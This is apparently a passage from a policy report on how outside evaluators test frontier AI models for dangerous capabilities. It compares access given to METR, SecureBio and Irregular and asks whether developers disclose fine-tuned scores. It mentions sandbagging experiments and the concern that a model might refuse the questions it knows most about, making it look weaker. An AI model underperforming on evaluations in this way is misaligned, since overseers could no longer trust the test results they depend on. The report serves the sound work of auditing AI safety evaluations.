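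METR has sometimes had better access to documents than to models. Anthropic showed METR all the text it had redacted from the public version of its 2025 pilot risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February 2026 risk report, drew on non-public material and still found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Letting METR fine-tune the model would not have fixed that problem, but records of what the models had been trained on could have confirmed or ruled out METR's later suspicion about Mythos 5.1.

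OpenAI gave SecureBio more versions of Astra to test: a pre-release version, a helpful-only version and two versions with safeguards. It also turned off the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. OpenAI does not mention giving SecureBio training access. Astra scored 57.8% on the VCT, the highest score SecureBio had measured, but on another SecureBio test it scored 61.6%, below GPT-5.6 Sol's 67.6%.

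Those scores leave out refused questions and come from the pre-release version. If Astra tended to refuse the questions it knew most about, leaving them out would make it look weaker. SecureBio also had the helpful-only version, and running the same test on it would have shown whether this explained the drop, but the card doesn't include that result.

In August, OpenAI had also promised to work with government agencies on testing Astra. The only outside results in the card's biology and cybersecurity assessments come from SecureBio and Irregular, a security company. OpenAI does not say in those assessments what access, if any, the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had, or whether either could fine-tune the model.

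Outside evaluators could reuse the design of the UK institute's sandbagging experiment, in which testers examined models before and after light tuning. For a hosted model, the developer would have to give the evaluator training access. The evaluator would also need a rule for abilities it failed to find, such as the safety margin in METR's 2024 guidance.

### Whether outsiders could tune well enough

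A developer might object that tuning by outsiders would prove little, because they have less experience with the model, less software and less time. The tests of Astra partly support this objection. Irregular tested Astra in closed environments with no public internet access. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, but none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts, with web access, up to 64 helper agents and runs of more than a day, got through the defences of a browser and an operating system.

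The targets differed, so the comparison is loose, but OpenAI would have had a much weaker case for the Critical level if Irregular's cyber results had been the only ones. A failed outside attempt to repeat the gpt-oss tuning would likewise prove little, but a successful one would be informative, because a similarly skilled misuser could probably achieve whatever an outside team achieves in two weeks.

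Dividing the work between the evaluator and the developer would answer much of the objection. The evaluator could write the test questions and keep them secret, while the developer tuned the model with its own software on practice examples the evaluator had approved. The evaluator would then score both the original and tuned models. This would make use of the developer's engineering, test the model on questions it had never seen, and keep the dangerous tuned copy on the developer's systems. The evaluator would still have to trust that the developer had tried hard to improve the model's score, so it should ask for learning curves and the settings tried.

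Computing costs are not a convincing reason to refuse, at least for light tuning. Anthropic's AAV test allowed a model up to 24 hours on one H100 chip per attempt, with eight attempts in each of five conditions. That is at most 960 hours for each model, or about $4,300 at $4.50 an hour, before the cost of running the model. A light tuning run like the one in the invented disclosure entry would add little to that. Heavier reinforcement learning costs far more, and an evaluator probably couldn't afford anything like the worst-case tuning of gpt-oss.

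Time is the harder constraint. METR used ten business days for three tests, which is half the period that the EU's Code of Practice gives as an example. Preparing examples, tuning the model, checking that the training had worked and testing again could easily take all ten days. Developers could ease this by giving evaluators access to an earlier version of the model, as Anthropic did with its own human testers, and repeating only the final scoring on the release version.

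### Attempts to measure disclosure

The main published comparisons record whether developers describe their tests, and in how much detail. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute rated Anthropic's chemical and biological results for Claude Opus 4, which covered more than ten evaluations, as highly detailed, and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed. The November 2025 edition of the institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* also noted details of method. For one developer's cyber tests, these included the environment and elicitation set-up, such as whether the model could run code.

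A developer can do well on that kind of measure without disclosing whether it tuned the model. Claude Opus 4's report was detailed, but it was one of the three that fell short on elicitation in the 2025 study of chemical and biological reporting.

Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* is a qualitative study of eight documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Samadi argues that such documents make a model publicly answerable even when the evidence that mattered most to the decision stays inside the company. Auditors could examine some of that evidence. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can now demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but has not done so.

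A more useful index for tuned scores would record, for each threshold decision, whether the developer had reported a tuned result, an untuned result, both or neither. Anthropic and OpenAI reported no tuned result for any of the five decisions in the table at the start of this section. In three of the five, the company already treated the threshold as reached, so the omission did no harm. In the other two, which ruled out CB-2 and Critical in biology, a tuned score could have changed the conclusion.
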